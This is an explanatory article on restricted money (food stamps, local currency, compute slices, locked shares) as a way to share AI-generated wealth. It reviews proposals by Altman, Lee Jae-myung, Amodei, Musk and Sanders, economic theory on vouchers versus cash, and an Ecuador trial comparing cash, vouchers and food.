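# Restricted currencies as a way to share wealth in an economy without wages

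## What restricted money is, and who proposes it for sharing AI wealth

Restricted money is purchasing power that its holder may spend only on certain goods, in certain places or before a certain date, or may not transfer to others. Food stamps, the American grocery benefit, are the best-known case. The government loads a monthly sum onto a payment card that can buy bread at a supermarket but not shoes or a bus fare. Cash can buy all of these, and a dollar is worth the same to its owner whether it came from a wage, a gift or a tax refund. Economists call this property fungibility.

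Governments and charities have mostly given restricted money to poor households, or to residents of districts whose shops were short of customers. Since about 2024, a few politicians and heads of AI companies have suggested giving versions of it to far more people, because they expect machines to take over so much work that wages will no longer support most households. Others who share that expectation want people to receive unrestricted cash instead.

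### Four limits on spending

An issuer can restrict money by limiting what it buys, as a grocery card does. It can limit where the money works, usually by registering sellers in one town or county. It can give the money an expiry date. It can also forbid the holder to sell the money or give it away. Most real schemes combine several of these limits.

| Instrument | What it buys | Where | When | Can the holder pass it on? |
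|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Anything | Anywhere in the country | Any time | Yes |
| Food stamps (US) | Groceries, but no alcohol, tobacco or most hot meals | Shops with a government authorisation | Balances lapse after months without use | No; selling them for cash is illegal |
| Housing vouchers (US) | Part of the rent on a home that passes inspection | Private landlords who agree to take part | A new holder has a fixed time to find a home | No |
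| Local gift certificates (South Korea) | Most things the member shops stock | Registered shops in one city or county | Often an expiry date | Depends on the form; paper changes hands easily |
| Expiring coupons | Anything, or a listed range | Participating sellers | Until the printed date | Often |
| Shares with a lock on sale | Nothing until the owner can sell | Does not apply | After the lock ends | No, during the lock |

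An in-kind transfer provides goods or services directly, such as a school lunch or care at a free city clinic. A voucher falls between an in-kind transfer and cash, since its holder still chooses the shop and the brand. Conditions on who may receive a benefit are separate from restrictions on how it can be spent. An unemployment benefit that requires proof of job-hunting can be paid in ordinary cash, and a government could give every resident a food card unconditionally.

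The other limits depend on the ban on transfer. If anyone could legally sell $100 of grocery credit for $95, a woman who wanted shoes could sell her credit, buy the shoes and be $5 worse off than with cash. The grocery limit would then restrict only the buyer of the credit, who presumably wanted groceries. The United States therefore punishes such sales, which officials call trafficking.

### Why income would need a new channel

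A post-labor economy is one in which machines do most valuable work and most people cannot live on wages. No country has one. Most households today live on their own wages, a relative's wages, or pensions and benefits that governments finance largely by taxing wages. If machines do the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, which is why some people expect AI to produce a post-labor economy. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman (2021) expected power to move from labor to capital and concluded that governments should tax companies and land, where most of the value would end up. His later changes of mind have drawn attention because he heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

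In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, the economists Trammell and Ho (2026) separate a severe version of the problem from a milder one. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI, including robots, that can replace people across the economy. In the severe version, many people can no longer earn a decent living, and those who enter the transition without savings cannot support themselves afterwards. In the milder version, plenty of well-paid jobs survive, but the share of national income that goes to owners of capital rises steeply, and inequality rises with it. Both versions call for some redistribution, but only the severe one would leave large numbers of people dependent on it for nearly everything they buy.

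In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the US government recommendations for unemployment of roughly 5%, 10%, and an unprecedented level. It recommends wage insurance and retraining grants for the first scenario and larger unemployment insurance for the second. It discusses lasting income replacement for a large share of the workforce only in the third, where it says it is less certain of the answers.

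*You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026), an investor's newsletter that strongly favours share ownership, cites official statistics showing that Americans earned $15.7 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025, or about $43 billion a day. The largest gifts from AI fortunes in October 2026 together equalled about two days of that pay. Giving every adult in the US, some 270 million people, $10,000 a year would take $2.7 trillion, about a sixth of total wages and benefits. Philanthropy cannot fund that every year, so the serious proposals involve either taxes or a public claim on company shares. The source of the money does not determine the form of the payment, and a government could tax AI companies and pay out the proceeds in cash, groceries or coupons.

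### A slice of computing capacity

Altman had supported universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every individual without a means test or work requirement, since at least 2016. On the technology podcast *All-In* in May 2024, he wondered whether the future "looks something more like Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income", according to extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. Compute is the processing capacity that runs AI models. Everybody would get a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, his name for some future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it, or donate it to somebody for cancer research. People would own part of the productivity instead of receiving dollars. He had already predicted that compute would be "the currency of the future", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*.

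The slice is very close to cash, in an amount that changes each month with the price of computing, because Altman included free resale in the idea from the start. Resale removes most of the restriction. Without it, the slice would look restricted on the four limits, since it buys only computing and presumably works only on the issuing company's machines. Suppose the slice entitles a person to *q* hours of computing a month, and the market price is *p* dollars an hour. Someone with no use for the computing can sell it for *p* × *q* dollars, less the cost of selling. Before that cost, 100 hours at $5 an hour would bring in $500 for rent and food. If the price drops to $3 the next month, the same hours would bring in $300.

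That price, *p*, could fall a long way. In the same interview Altman hoped for "intelligence too cheap to meter", and a fixed number of hours would then resell for almost nothing. A proportional share would hold its value better. If *N* people share a total capacity of *K* hours equally, each share is worth *p* × *K* / *N*, which can rise if capacity grows faster than the price falls. Altman's talk of owning part of the productivity fits a proportional share. The payment would then resemble a dividend from the computing industry, except that each household, or a broker acting for it, would first have to sell its hours for dollars. Altman gave no amounts and, as TechSpot observed, did not elaborate.

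In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with compute. This objection is decisive if people may not sell their share of compute. It is weaker against Altman's version, which allows resale, because a tenant who finds a buyer can pay rent with the proceeds. Weeks also objects that the benefit would run through infrastructure that AI companies own, whereas elected legislatures set and revise a tax-financed payment, and voters can replace the legislators. Resale does not solve this problem, because a company that can change its terms of service could end the right to resell, leaving the tenant with compute her landlord does not want.

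Altman's motive does not seem to be distrust of the recipients. TechSpot reports that in the 2024 interview he also said of poor people that "if you could just give people money, they would make good decisions". He wanted people to own a part of what AI produces, and two years later he was firmer about it. On 30 April 2026, he told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Weeks quotes him as saying that a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". He now favoured "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, takes him to mean that cash alone is too little, which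 would still allow for cash combined with something else.

By then OpenAI's plans had come to favor shares over compute. In April 2026 an OpenAI policy paper called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake. In July, Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to an American sovereign fund, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

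### Basic income in local currency

Lee Jae-myung, South Korea's president since 2025, has made the most explicit argument from automation to a restricted payment. He made it on 3 August 2024, while running to lead the Democratic Party, at a party rally in Iksan, in the south-western province of Jeonbuk. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "Annual Basic Income of 2 Million Won..."*, he said that AI robots would take over human jobs and raise productivity without limit, while people would lose their work and be unable to earn anything. Society would split into a few ultra-rich and a poor majority, he said, and the community could not survive. He proposed a "basic society" that took responsibility for everyone's livelihood, with a basic income that the state would pay in local currency, at higher rates the farther the recipient lived from Seoul.

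Local currency here means money that a public authority issues or backs and that only registered sellers in one area accept. Lee suggested a small version for Muju, a rural county of 23,000 people. The county and the province around it could each contribute 1 million won per resident per year, giving everyone 2 million won. Multiplied by the population, that comes to 46 billion won a year. Lee suggested that the payments would draw people back to Muju. He cited a township near the northern border where, he said, a payment of 150,000 won per person had reversed a long fall in population.

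Lee makes two separate arguments in the speech. The first is that robots will take away wages, so people will need a basic income. This does not explain why recipients should have to spend the money in their own county. The second is about rural decline. Money that works only in Muju cannot be spent at a department store in Seoul, so Muju's shops keep the business and the county keeps its people. Automation could connect the two arguments, since village shops lose customers when residents lose their wages, but Lee does not make that link. The place limit most directly protects shopkeepers. Recipients lose little if they would have shopped in Muju anyway, but more if they need something it does not sell.

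Lee Jae-myung's government has since begun a pilot that pays residents of shrinking rural areas 150,000 won each in local gift certificates, and it has started on a national plan. Asia Business Daily's *Government Launches Institutionalization of Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Income'* (April 2026) describes a new team at the Ministry of Health and Welfare, the first in any central department to work only on basic income. Officials justified the work by citing the structural unemployment they expect from AI, and they see the falling number of job openings for young graduates as an early sign of it. They hope to start a trial in 2027 among young and middle-aged adults, whom child allowances and the basic pension don't cover.

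The ministry prefers a "participation income", which people would earn through socially useful activities that the state would certify and monitor. This condition applies to receiving the money and leaves open how people may spend it. Funding is also unsettled. In his 2022 presidential campaign, Lee proposed a land tax to raise about 50 trillion won and a carbon tax to raise about 64 trillion, and the opposition attacked both as a burden on business.

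### Free services, and why lists of goods are rare

Universal basic services would give people goods and services instead of money. Trammell and Ho describe the idea as free public services on the scale of the Nordic welfare states, extended to needs that those states do not fully cover, such as food and housing. It is a form of in-kind transfer, and in one respect the most restrictive proposal, because recipients cannot move value between uses. For example, someone who doesn't need a bus pass cannot put its value toward a larger flat.

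Few proposals for sharing AI wealth would limit people to a list of permitted goods, as food stamps do. The economists Trammell and Ho write that "we rarely hear" the idea of restricting transfers to approved necessities, and the only exception they name is universal basic services, which they consider uncommon. They give no count of proposals, but the best-known ones fit their impression. Altman would let people sell their compute and spend the proceeds on anything. Lee would limit where people can spend the money but not what they can buy. The American proposals for cash and dividends name no permitted goods. Anthropic's plan for 10% unemployment includes what it calls "basic-needs relief", which comes nearest in name, but this is temporary help on top of unemployment insurance, and the phrase could cover money as well as food parcels.

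The best evidence on restricted money concerns food vouchers, which researchers have studied more than any other form but which people who write about AI wealth propose least. The evidence still matters to these writers because the United States already runs a national system of cards, authorised shops and lists of goods, which a legislature could build on if it had to support tens of millions of people without wages.

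### Shares that people may not sell

In Trammell and Ho's classification, universal basic capital means the government gives each citizen income-producing assets, such as part of an index fund or shares in AI companies, and people live off the dividends. The government may limit how much of these assets they can sell, either temporarily or permanently. People can still spend the dividends as ordinary cash, unlike money restricted to a list of approved groceries.

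An obvious reason for such a limit is that some people would sell early, spend the proceeds and face old age with nothing. Trammell and Ho give a second reason, which applies even if nobody makes a mistake. If capital produces nearly all income, whoever controls it may gain undue political power, and each citizen who sells a share for a sensible private reason adds a little to that concentration. On this argument, a limit on sales protects other citizens as well as the seller. Trammell and Ho also report the common worry that a cash income depends on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs its citizens' labor. Their partial answer is that rich countries already support the elderly and the disabled, whose labor the market values little, and that nothing makes such transfers impossible to sustain. Shares would be a firmer guarantee than a cash income only as long as people still held them.

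A scheme of this kind already exists in the United States, where the Treasury has opened investment accounts called Trump Accounts in the names of more than 60 million children. PBS News reports in *Trump Accounts expand to millions of children, but new rules raise questions* (2026) that donors can now give shares in individual companies, which families can neither choose nor reject. According to Diamandis, families must keep the shares for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. Months earlier, Anthropic had argued for widening what the accounts may hold, because at the time they could hold index funds but no direct stakes in AI companies.

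Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, is making the largest use of the new rule. In October 2026 he promised one SpaceX share to every child in the country. Almazora (2026), in *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test*, pointed out that this would leave tens of millions of children with a concentrated holding that their parents could not sell. In November Musk doubled the offer to two shares, one from him and one from the company, for about 72 million children. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, put the total at $18.35 billion, or roughly $255 a child. Musk gave no date for the new distribution. Between the two promises the share price fell by about 13%, and a family whose child already held a locked share could not have sold it. A cash gift would have avoided that risk, as would a share that the family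 could sell on the first day and move into an index fund.

### Proposals for plain cash

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports cash payments, though only as a last step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a personal essay from June 2026 that shares its title with his company's framework, he asks governments to first slow job losses with wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If demand for labor still falls permanently, he expects much of the workforce to need long-term income support. He mentions universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, and universal capital accounts, without choosing between them. He suggests no limit on what recipients may buy.

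Musk promises more but explains less. He predicts that within 10 to 20 years people will have a "universal high income", work will be optional and nobody will need to save. Weeks summarises his posts of April 2026 as a forecast of productivity gains so large that scarcity disappears, and Musk gives no funding plan beyond that forecast. Although he talks about future income, he has so far offered only locked shares.

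US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that combines public ownership with a cash payment (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, creating a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. The fund would initially pay a dividend of 5% a year, or about $1,000 for each American. People could spend the dividend on anything, but they could not sell a stake because the fund would hold the shares. The dividends would total about $350 billion a year, a little over 2% of what Americans earned from work in 2025.

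Even a pure cash income might carry one limit. Trammell and Ho suggest governments could restrict borrowing against future payments, as American law already does with Social Security, so that nobody can sign away years of income for a lump sum. Recipients could spend each payment as they liked once it arrived, but they couldn't transfer their right to later payments.

The strictest case for cash comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), a charity that links basic income groups around the world. BIEN's *About basic income* lists five characteristics of a basic income: it is paid periodically, in cash, to individuals rather than households, to everybody, and without a means test or a requirement to be willing to work. BIEN defines cash as a medium of exchange that lets people decide what to spend it on, and expressly excludes food, services and "vouchers dedicated to a specific use".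 Universal basic services don't meet this requirement, and neither would Altman's slice, at least until its owner had sold it.

Lee's certificates are a harder case, because holders can buy most ordinary things with them, though only in one county. BIEN began its notice of the rural pilot by saying that this version does not meet its definition. Two possible reasons under that definition are that money accepted only in registered local shops is a poor medium of exchange, and that the payments go only to residents of areas that are losing people. BIEN adopted its present wording at its 2016 congress in Seoul, but some within the network would apply it less strictly. *Relaxing Conditions on 'Basic Income'*, an essay on BIEN's site, argues that affiliated groups use the term in different ways and that the network should admit it. Lee calls his payment a basic income, and so do the Korean ministries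 that now have to design one.

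## What economic theory predicts a restriction will do

The standard analysis of restricted money dates from 1945, when the agricultural economist Herman Southworth worked out how public food subsidies change what families buy. In his analysis, a food voucher works exactly like cash if it is worth less than the food the family would have bought if given the same sum in cash. If the voucher is worth more, the family ends up with food it would rather have exchanged for something else.

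### When a voucher works like cash

Suppose a household earns $1,000 a month in wages and wants to spend 30% of its budget on food. Without help, it spends $300 on food and $700 on everything else. If the government gives it $300 a month in food vouchers that it cannot sell, its budget rises to $1,300, and it wants to spend 30% of that, or $390, on food. It pays with the $300 of vouchers and $90 in cash, which leaves $910 of its wages for everything else.

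With $300 in cash instead, the household would also have had $1,300 and bought the same $390 of food and $910 of other things. The $300 in vouchers mostly pays for food the household was already buying, so it frees $210 of wages for other uses and raises food spending by only $90. Economists call a household inframarginal if, like this one, it would spend more on the listed goods than its voucher covers.

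The vouchers remove some choices. With $1,300 in cash, the household could spend $1,200 on rent and clothes and $100 on food. With vouchers, it can spend at most its $1,000 of wages on things other than food. This limit doesn't make the household worse off, because it wants to spend only $910 on those things.

The general condition needs three quantities. Let *F* be what the household spent on food before it received help, and *V* the value of the voucher. Let *m* be the household's marginal propensity to consume food, meaning the share of an extra dollar that it spends on food. If the household received *V* in cash, it would want *F* + *mV* of food. The voucher binds, or forces the household to take more food than it would choose, when *V* is larger than that:

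*V* > *F* / (1 − *m*)

Here *F* is $300 and *m* is 0.3, so a voucher starts to bind at about $429. Real American households spend only about ten cents of an extra dollar of cash on groceries, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How do American families spend food benefits?* With *m* at 0.1, the threshold drops to about $333, so the $300 voucher still makes no difference. The threshold also falls as wages fall, and for a household with no other income, every voucher binds.

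If the voucher doubles to $600, the household has $1,600 and would like to spend $480 of it on food. But its vouchers buy nothing else, so it takes $600 of food and spends its $1,000 of wages on the rest. It ends up with $120 more food than it wanted, but loses much less than $120 because the extra food is still worth something to it. Under the usual formula for a household that spends fixed shares of its budget, $600 in vouchers is worth about $580 in cash. The loss grows quickly with larger vouchers, and $900 in vouchers is worth only about $785.

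A shorter list of goods also makes a voucher more likely to bind. Kahle's (1945) *Notes on "The Economics of Public Measures to Subsidize Food Consumption"* extended the analysis to individual commodities. If a voucher buys only milk, *F* is the household's milk bill, and even a $50 voucher would probably buy more milk than most families want.

All this assumes that recipients can't resell their vouchers and can add their own money, which food stamps allow but some other government benefits don't. Currie and Gahvari's (2008) review of the economics of restricted help, *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, contrasts food stamps with free housing of a fixed size. A tenant who would have paid $500 for a flat cannot add $100 to a free one worth $400. She must accept the smaller flat or pay the full $500 elsewhere. Everyone would therefore prefer cash, except a tenant who would have chosen exactly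 that flat. Free public services can have the same drawback when users cannot pay extra to improve them.

### Vouchers as food money

Richard Thaler's rival theory, mental accounting, holds that households sort money into separate mental accounts according to its source or intended use. A household might think of its vouchers as food money and so increase its food spending by more than it would after an equal pay rise. If it put half of its $300 in vouchers toward extra food, its food bill would rise from $300 to $450, instead of the $390 that Southworth's analysis implies. The theory predicts the direction of the difference but not its size, which researchers have to estimate.

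Both accounts predict that food spending rises after vouchers arrive, and that households with binding vouchers buy extra food. The accounts can be told apart by testing whether a dollar of vouchers raises food spending among inframarginal households by more than a dollar of cash does. If money is fungible, the two effects are equal. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, found in supermarket records that each dollar of benefits raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents, and that each dollar of cash raised it by much less.

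Mental accounting also implies that households that feel well supplied with food money will use fewer coupons and buy fewer store brands when shopping for groceries, but stay just as careful about other purchases. Households that treat their vouchers as cash have no reason to become less thrifty with groceries alone.

If people think this way, an issuer could change what they buy without restricting their spending. Microeconomic Insights cites two payments as support for the hypothesis, a labeled cash transfer in Morocco and Britain's Winter Fuel Payment, which is cash named for its purpose. It would also be harder to say whether recipients lose from a restriction, because the household that spent $450 on food could have moved $60 back to its other bills and chose not to.

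### Screening out people who do not need help

By Southworth's reasoning, a recipient never gains from a restriction, so any argument for one has to rest on someone else's gain or on an indirect benefit. One such argument is that restrictions can reduce fraud. Governments cannot see who is poor, and an offer of cash attracts people who only claim to be. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that a well-chosen restriction deters impostors more than it hurts the intended recipients.

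In one housing example, the government pays $5,000 a year to people who report an income of $1,000. Honest recipients have $6,000 in all and spend $2,000 of it on cheap housing. Impostors hide another $9,000 of income, so they have $15,000 and spend $4,000 of it on better housing. If the government instead gives $3,000 in cash and a cheap home worth $2,000, honest recipients lose nothing, because they were renting such homes anyway. Impostors don't want the home and value it at less than $2,000, so they gain less from cheating. With fewer impostors, the government can afford to give each recipient more.

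Nichols and Zeckhauser went further and argued that the restriction should hurt the intended recipient a little. A small push away from her preferred choice does her almost no harm, just as a voucher slightly above the threshold does the household very little harm. The same push hurts the impostor a lot, because he is already far from his preferred choice. They illustrated this with a limit on earnings. In their example, one person can earn twice as much per hour as another, and the government sees only their incomes. If the low earner may work as much as she likes, she earns 4.375 units, and the government can give her at most 1.25 units before the high earner is tempted to work less and claim the money himself. If recipients may earn no more than 3.6 units, the payment can rise to 1.575, and the low earner is better off despite the limit.

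The argument works only for goods that needy people want more of than impostors with the same reported income do. It also depends on quality, because officials who supply better homes than poor tenants would choose for themselves impose a loss on the tenants and make fraud more attractive.

Currie and Gahvari found little evidence that screening explains actual programs. American welfare offices check incomes before handing out benefits, rather than relying on the type of benefit to deter people who don't need it. Burdensome rules often exclude the neediest applicants, who have the most trouble complying. The bland free lunches in one Jamaican school program did attract mainly poorer families, but they cost $400 a year per child and households valued them at about $158. The screening argument does not apply to a universal income, because everyone is eligible.

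### Harm to other people

Taxpayers may care whether a poor neighbour goes hungry but not whether he owns a television. Currie and Gahvari use a small model to show why such taxpayers would prefer to give food. Their model has equal numbers of rich people with incomes of $525 and poor people with incomes of $100. Poor people care equally about food and other goods. Rich people have the same tastes but also get a little satisfaction from the food poor people eat.

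Given the model's weights for each group, the best policy is to tax each rich person $125 and give each poor person $125 of food. The poor person spends her own $100 on other things. If she received the $125 in cash instead, she would spend half of her $225 on food, or $112.50, so the restriction adds $12.50 of food. By the model's measure of her satisfaction, the restriction leaves her as badly off as losing about $1.40 in cash would, while the rich gain from seeing her eat more.

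This reason applies only if the voucher changes what the household buys. The household with $1,000 in wages buys $390 of food whether it gets vouchers or cash, so taxpayers who want it to eat more gain nothing from the restriction unless mental accounting leads it to buy more food with vouchers than with cash. The model also assumes that taxpayers' feelings are a legitimate reason to limit other people's choices, which many people would dispute on moral grounds.

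The case for restrictions is stronger for children. Parents decide what a child eats and whether she goes to school, and they may not consider all of her interests or the later harm to society if she does badly. A government might therefore provide school meals for children but give adults cash. This argument supports goods aimed at children, but does little to justify a grocery card for adults who live alone.

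Currie and Gahvari concluded that paternalism and concern about what others consume are the leading explanations for why governments give goods instead of money. This conclusion is about governments' motives and does not settle whether recipients would be better off with cash.

### Lower prices when goods arrive

A government can lower the price of a good by adding to its supply. Coate, Johnson and Zeckhauser (1994), in *Pecuniary Redistribution through In-Kind Programs*, describe a country that wants to help city dwellers at the expense of farmers but has no way to tax the farmers. It can import food and distribute it in the cities, which lowers the price, so every buyer saves money and farmers earn less. If the price fell by 10%, a household buying food that used to cost $390 would save $39, on top of any food the government gave it.

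The gain to buyers comes out of sellers' incomes, and some of those sellers may be poor. The method also works only if extra supply lowers the price and sellers were earning more than they needed to stay in business. Private suppliers may also cut back. Currie and Gahvari cite an estimate that every 100 units of subsidised housing in the United States added only 75 to the total, because private builders built fewer. They also cite evidence that Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, raised medical costs because it made patients indifferent to prices.

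A food voucher that makes people buy more food than they would with cash adds to demand without adding to supply, so it can push the price up. Lowering prices is therefore a reason to deliver rice or build flats, but not to issue cards that work in existing shops.

Goods can also protect people against price rises. A family that receives 100 kilograms of rice a month still gets 100 kilograms when the price doubles, whereas a $100 voucher then buys half as much. *In-kind transfers as insurance*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, shows that this protection is valuable if prices tend to be high when an extra rupee matters most to the household. It finds that low-income Indian households meet this condition, using calorie shortfalls to measure need. A cash payment that rose promptly with food prices would give similar protection, so the case for rice is strongest where the government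 adjusts payments slowly or not at all.

### The expectation of rescue

Some people may spend freely because they expect others to help if things go wrong. The economist James Buchanan named this problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. Suppose a man has a 5% chance each year of a $10,000 medical bill. Insurance would cost about $500, and the government gives him that amount in cash. If he believes a charity would pay the bill, he has a good reason to spend the $500 on something else. If the bill comes, donors pay it after taxpayers have already given him the money for insurance.

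Coate (1995), in *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, showed that a government can avoid this by giving poor people insurance instead of cash. Promising never to rescue anyone would not be enough, because private charities might still step in. The man in this example is making a sensible choice given how others will behave, so the argument does not assume that poor people handle money badly.

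People who lose their benefits once they escape poverty bear the cost of learning a trade but keep only part of the gain, so they have less reason to train. A government can offset this by offering training instead of cash, as the economists Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman argued in 1991.

Currie and Gahvari call the Samaritan's dilemma an attractive possibility that the evidence does not obviously contradict. It is a good reason to restrict help to things that protect people later, such as insurance, training or savings, but gives little reason to limit this week's shopping. Among the proposals for sharing AI wealth, it fits best with shares that people may not sell. Even a citizen who planned her finances carefully would have a reason to sell her shares early if she expected public support in old age, and a ban on selling would prevent that.

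### Work incentives and political support

Taxes on earnings discourage work, and some economists have argued that giving people goods that make work easier, such as free child care, can partly offset this. One study that Currie and Gahvari describe compared American mothers whose youngest child had just qualified for free kindergarten with mothers whose child had just missed the age limit. Free places raised the share of mothers in work by four to five percentage points. But few restricted programs have this effect, and much of the money goes to older people who no longer work. Where machines do most of the work, encouraging people to take jobs would be an even weaker reason for restrictions.

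Restricted programs may also be harder to abolish, because the sellers of the goods defend them. When American politicians overhauled cash welfare in the 1990s, some proposed turning food stamps into cash as well. Farm interests and campaigners for the poor both resisted, and food stamps avoided the drastic restructuring that cash welfare went through. A household that depended on public payments might reasonably accept some loss of choice in return for a program more likely to survive. But the evidence that restrictions protect programs is thin, and Currie and Gahvari found that most models of the politics do not address why help takes the form of goods.

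### Equal shares of particular goods

In 1970 the American economist James Tobin observed that many people accept that some earn far more than others, but still want everyone to have adequate food, medical care and housing. He called this view specific egalitarianism. It values equality in certain goods for its own sake, however unequally cars or holidays are distributed. This gives a reason for restriction that does not depend on fraud, prices or careless spending.

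Dimand (2003) explains in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality: The Legacy of James Tobin* that Tobin paired equal shares of essential goods with a negative income tax, under which the state pays cash to people whose income falls below a set level. The cash would reduce poverty without interfering with prices, and a short list of essentials would be kept partly outside the market.

A food card guarantees everyone a minimum but does not make shares equal, because richer people can still buy as much as they like. Public health care in Britain allows similar inequality, since patients can also pay for private treatment. To make shares equal, a government would have to give everybody the same ration and forbid both resale and extra purchases. Few people would want that for bread, and it would serve little purpose if bakers could bake more.

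Tobin stressed that the choice between prices and quotas depends on how easily supply can grow. When supply is fixed, whatever one family buys is unavailable to others, and a higher price only determines who gets it.

### When rationing beats prices

*Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...* (Weitzman 1977) compares prices with rationing for a good in fixed supply. Prices let people who want more of the good buy more of it, but they also favour people with more money. An equal ration removes that advantage, but it gives everyone the same amount regardless of need.

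In the model a person's demand for the good is

*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*

where *A* and *B* are constants and *p* is the price. The symbol *ε* measures need, and it is positive for someone who needs more than average and negative for someone who needs less. The symbol *λ* measures how much an extra dollar matters to the person, so it is higher for poorer people. Its average is 1. A given price therefore deters a poor buyer more than a rich one with the same need.

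Weitzman defines the ideal share as the average share plus *ε*, which is what each person would buy if everyone had the same income. He scores each method by the average squared distance between what people get and their ideal share. For rationing this equals *V*[*ε*], the variance of needs, because an equal ration misses each person's ideal by exactly *ε*. For prices it equals *B*²*p*²*V*[*λ*], the variance that unequal incomes add to purchases. Prices do better when

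*V*[*ε*] > *B*²*p*²*V*[*λ*]

In a small example, four people share 40 units of heating fuel. Ideally, the two with cold homes should get 12 units each and the two with warm homes should get 8 each. One person in each pair is rich and the other is poor.

| Person | Ideal share | Equal ration | Prices, large income gap | Prices, small income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, cold home | 12 | 10 | 15 | 13 |
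| Poor, cold home | 12 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Rich, warm home | 8 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Poor, warm home | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

When the income gap is large, a rich person in a warm home buys more fuel than a poor person in a cold one, and an equal ration works better than prices. When the gap is small, people in cold homes buy the most, and prices work better. A government could use sales data to estimate how much need and income each affect purchases, by comparing the variation in purchases among people with the same income with the variation across the whole population.

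Weitzman's model covers only who gets the good and leaves out who receives the money that buyers pay, which he warned might matter most of all. The model also assumes a fixed supply, so its result applies better to homes in a city with no room to build than to food, which farms or machines can produce more of.

If people may sell their ration tickets, both buyer and seller are better off than if resale were banned, but the good may no longer reach those who need it most. Altman's slice of computing capacity is an equal ration that people could sell, so it would spread the value of computing evenly, but the computing itself would go to whoever paid for it.

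According to *Queues, Rations, and Market* (1987), a main argument for queues and rations is that governments cannot subsidise the incomes of the poor directly. A state that could pay every household an income out of taxes on AI companies could narrow the income gap with cash. In Weitzman's formula, a narrower gap makes *V*[*λ*] smaller, which strengthens the case for letting people buy what they need at market prices.

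## Randomised trials of cash against vouchers and food

To test Southworth's prediction that inframarginal households treat vouchers like cash, researchers have randomly assigned some neighbourhoods to receive cash and others to receive vouchers or food worth about the same. Because the assignment is random, large differences in what people later eat come from the form of the help, not the kind of household that received it.

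### Forty dollars in three forms

In *Cash, food, or vouchers?*, Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues (2014) compared the three forms of aid in northern Ecuador. The United Nations World Food Programme ran the scheme for Colombian refugees and poor Ecuadorians in seven towns. From May to October 2011 it gave each household $40 a month in cash, vouchers or food, about a tenth of what the average household consumed.

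Cash recipients drew the money from cash machines. Voucher recipients had 30 days to spend theirs in certain supermarkets on approved foods, including cereals, vegetables, meat, milk and eggs. Food recipients collected 24 kg of rice, 8 kg of lentils, 4 litres of oil and 8 cans of sardines. All three groups had to attend monthly nutrition classes. Some neighbourhoods received nothing, for comparison. The researchers interviewed 2,357 households before the first payment and about 90% of them again after the last.

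The researchers measured diets partly with the food consumption score, which counts how many days a week a household eats each type of food and gives more weight to the nutritious ones.

| | Food parcels | Vouchers | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of food eaten per person | +20% | +15% | +14% |
| Calories per person | +21% | +18% | +12% |
| Food consumption score | +12% | +16% | +11% |
| Agency's cost to deliver one payment | $11.46 | $3.27 | $2.99 |
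| Recipient's monthly expenses to collect it | $2.12 | $1.65 | $1.46 |
| Recipient's time travelling and waiting | 93 minutes | 92 minutes | 45 minutes |

The value of the food people ate rose in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. This fits Southworth's prediction. The average person in the sample already ate about $48 worth of food a month, so $40 for a whole household was well within its food budget.

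The groups differed in which foods they ate. Food parcels raised calories by more than cash did. They also raised calories by more than vouchers did, but that difference could be due to chance. Vouchers raised the food consumption score most, though the margin was barely statistically significant. Voucher households ate vegetables, eggs and dairy products on more days than parcel households, and fish and pulses on more days than cash households.

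The parcel changed diets because it contained more of certain foods than households would otherwise have eaten, even though it did not exceed what they would have eaten in total. The median household had been eating about 2 kg of pulses and hardly any fish, and the parcel contained 8 kg of lentils and more than 3 kg of sardines. Households reported that they had eaten 63% of their latest parcel, saved 29% and shared most of the rest, and almost none sold any.

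It is doubtful that the extra calories did any good. Food parcels raised calorie intake by about 15% even in households already eating more than 2,100 calories per adult a day. According to research that Hidrobo and colleagues cite, both cash and food led women in Mexico to gain weight, and women who were already obese gained the most.

Cash also reduced borrowing, which a survey of meals doesn't measure. Households that received cash borrowed 28% less than the comparison group, or about $52 less over six months. The researchers estimate that this may explain some of cash's smaller effect on consumption. A family that uses the cash in place of a loan eats no better that month, but it owes less afterwards.

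### Total food and particular foods

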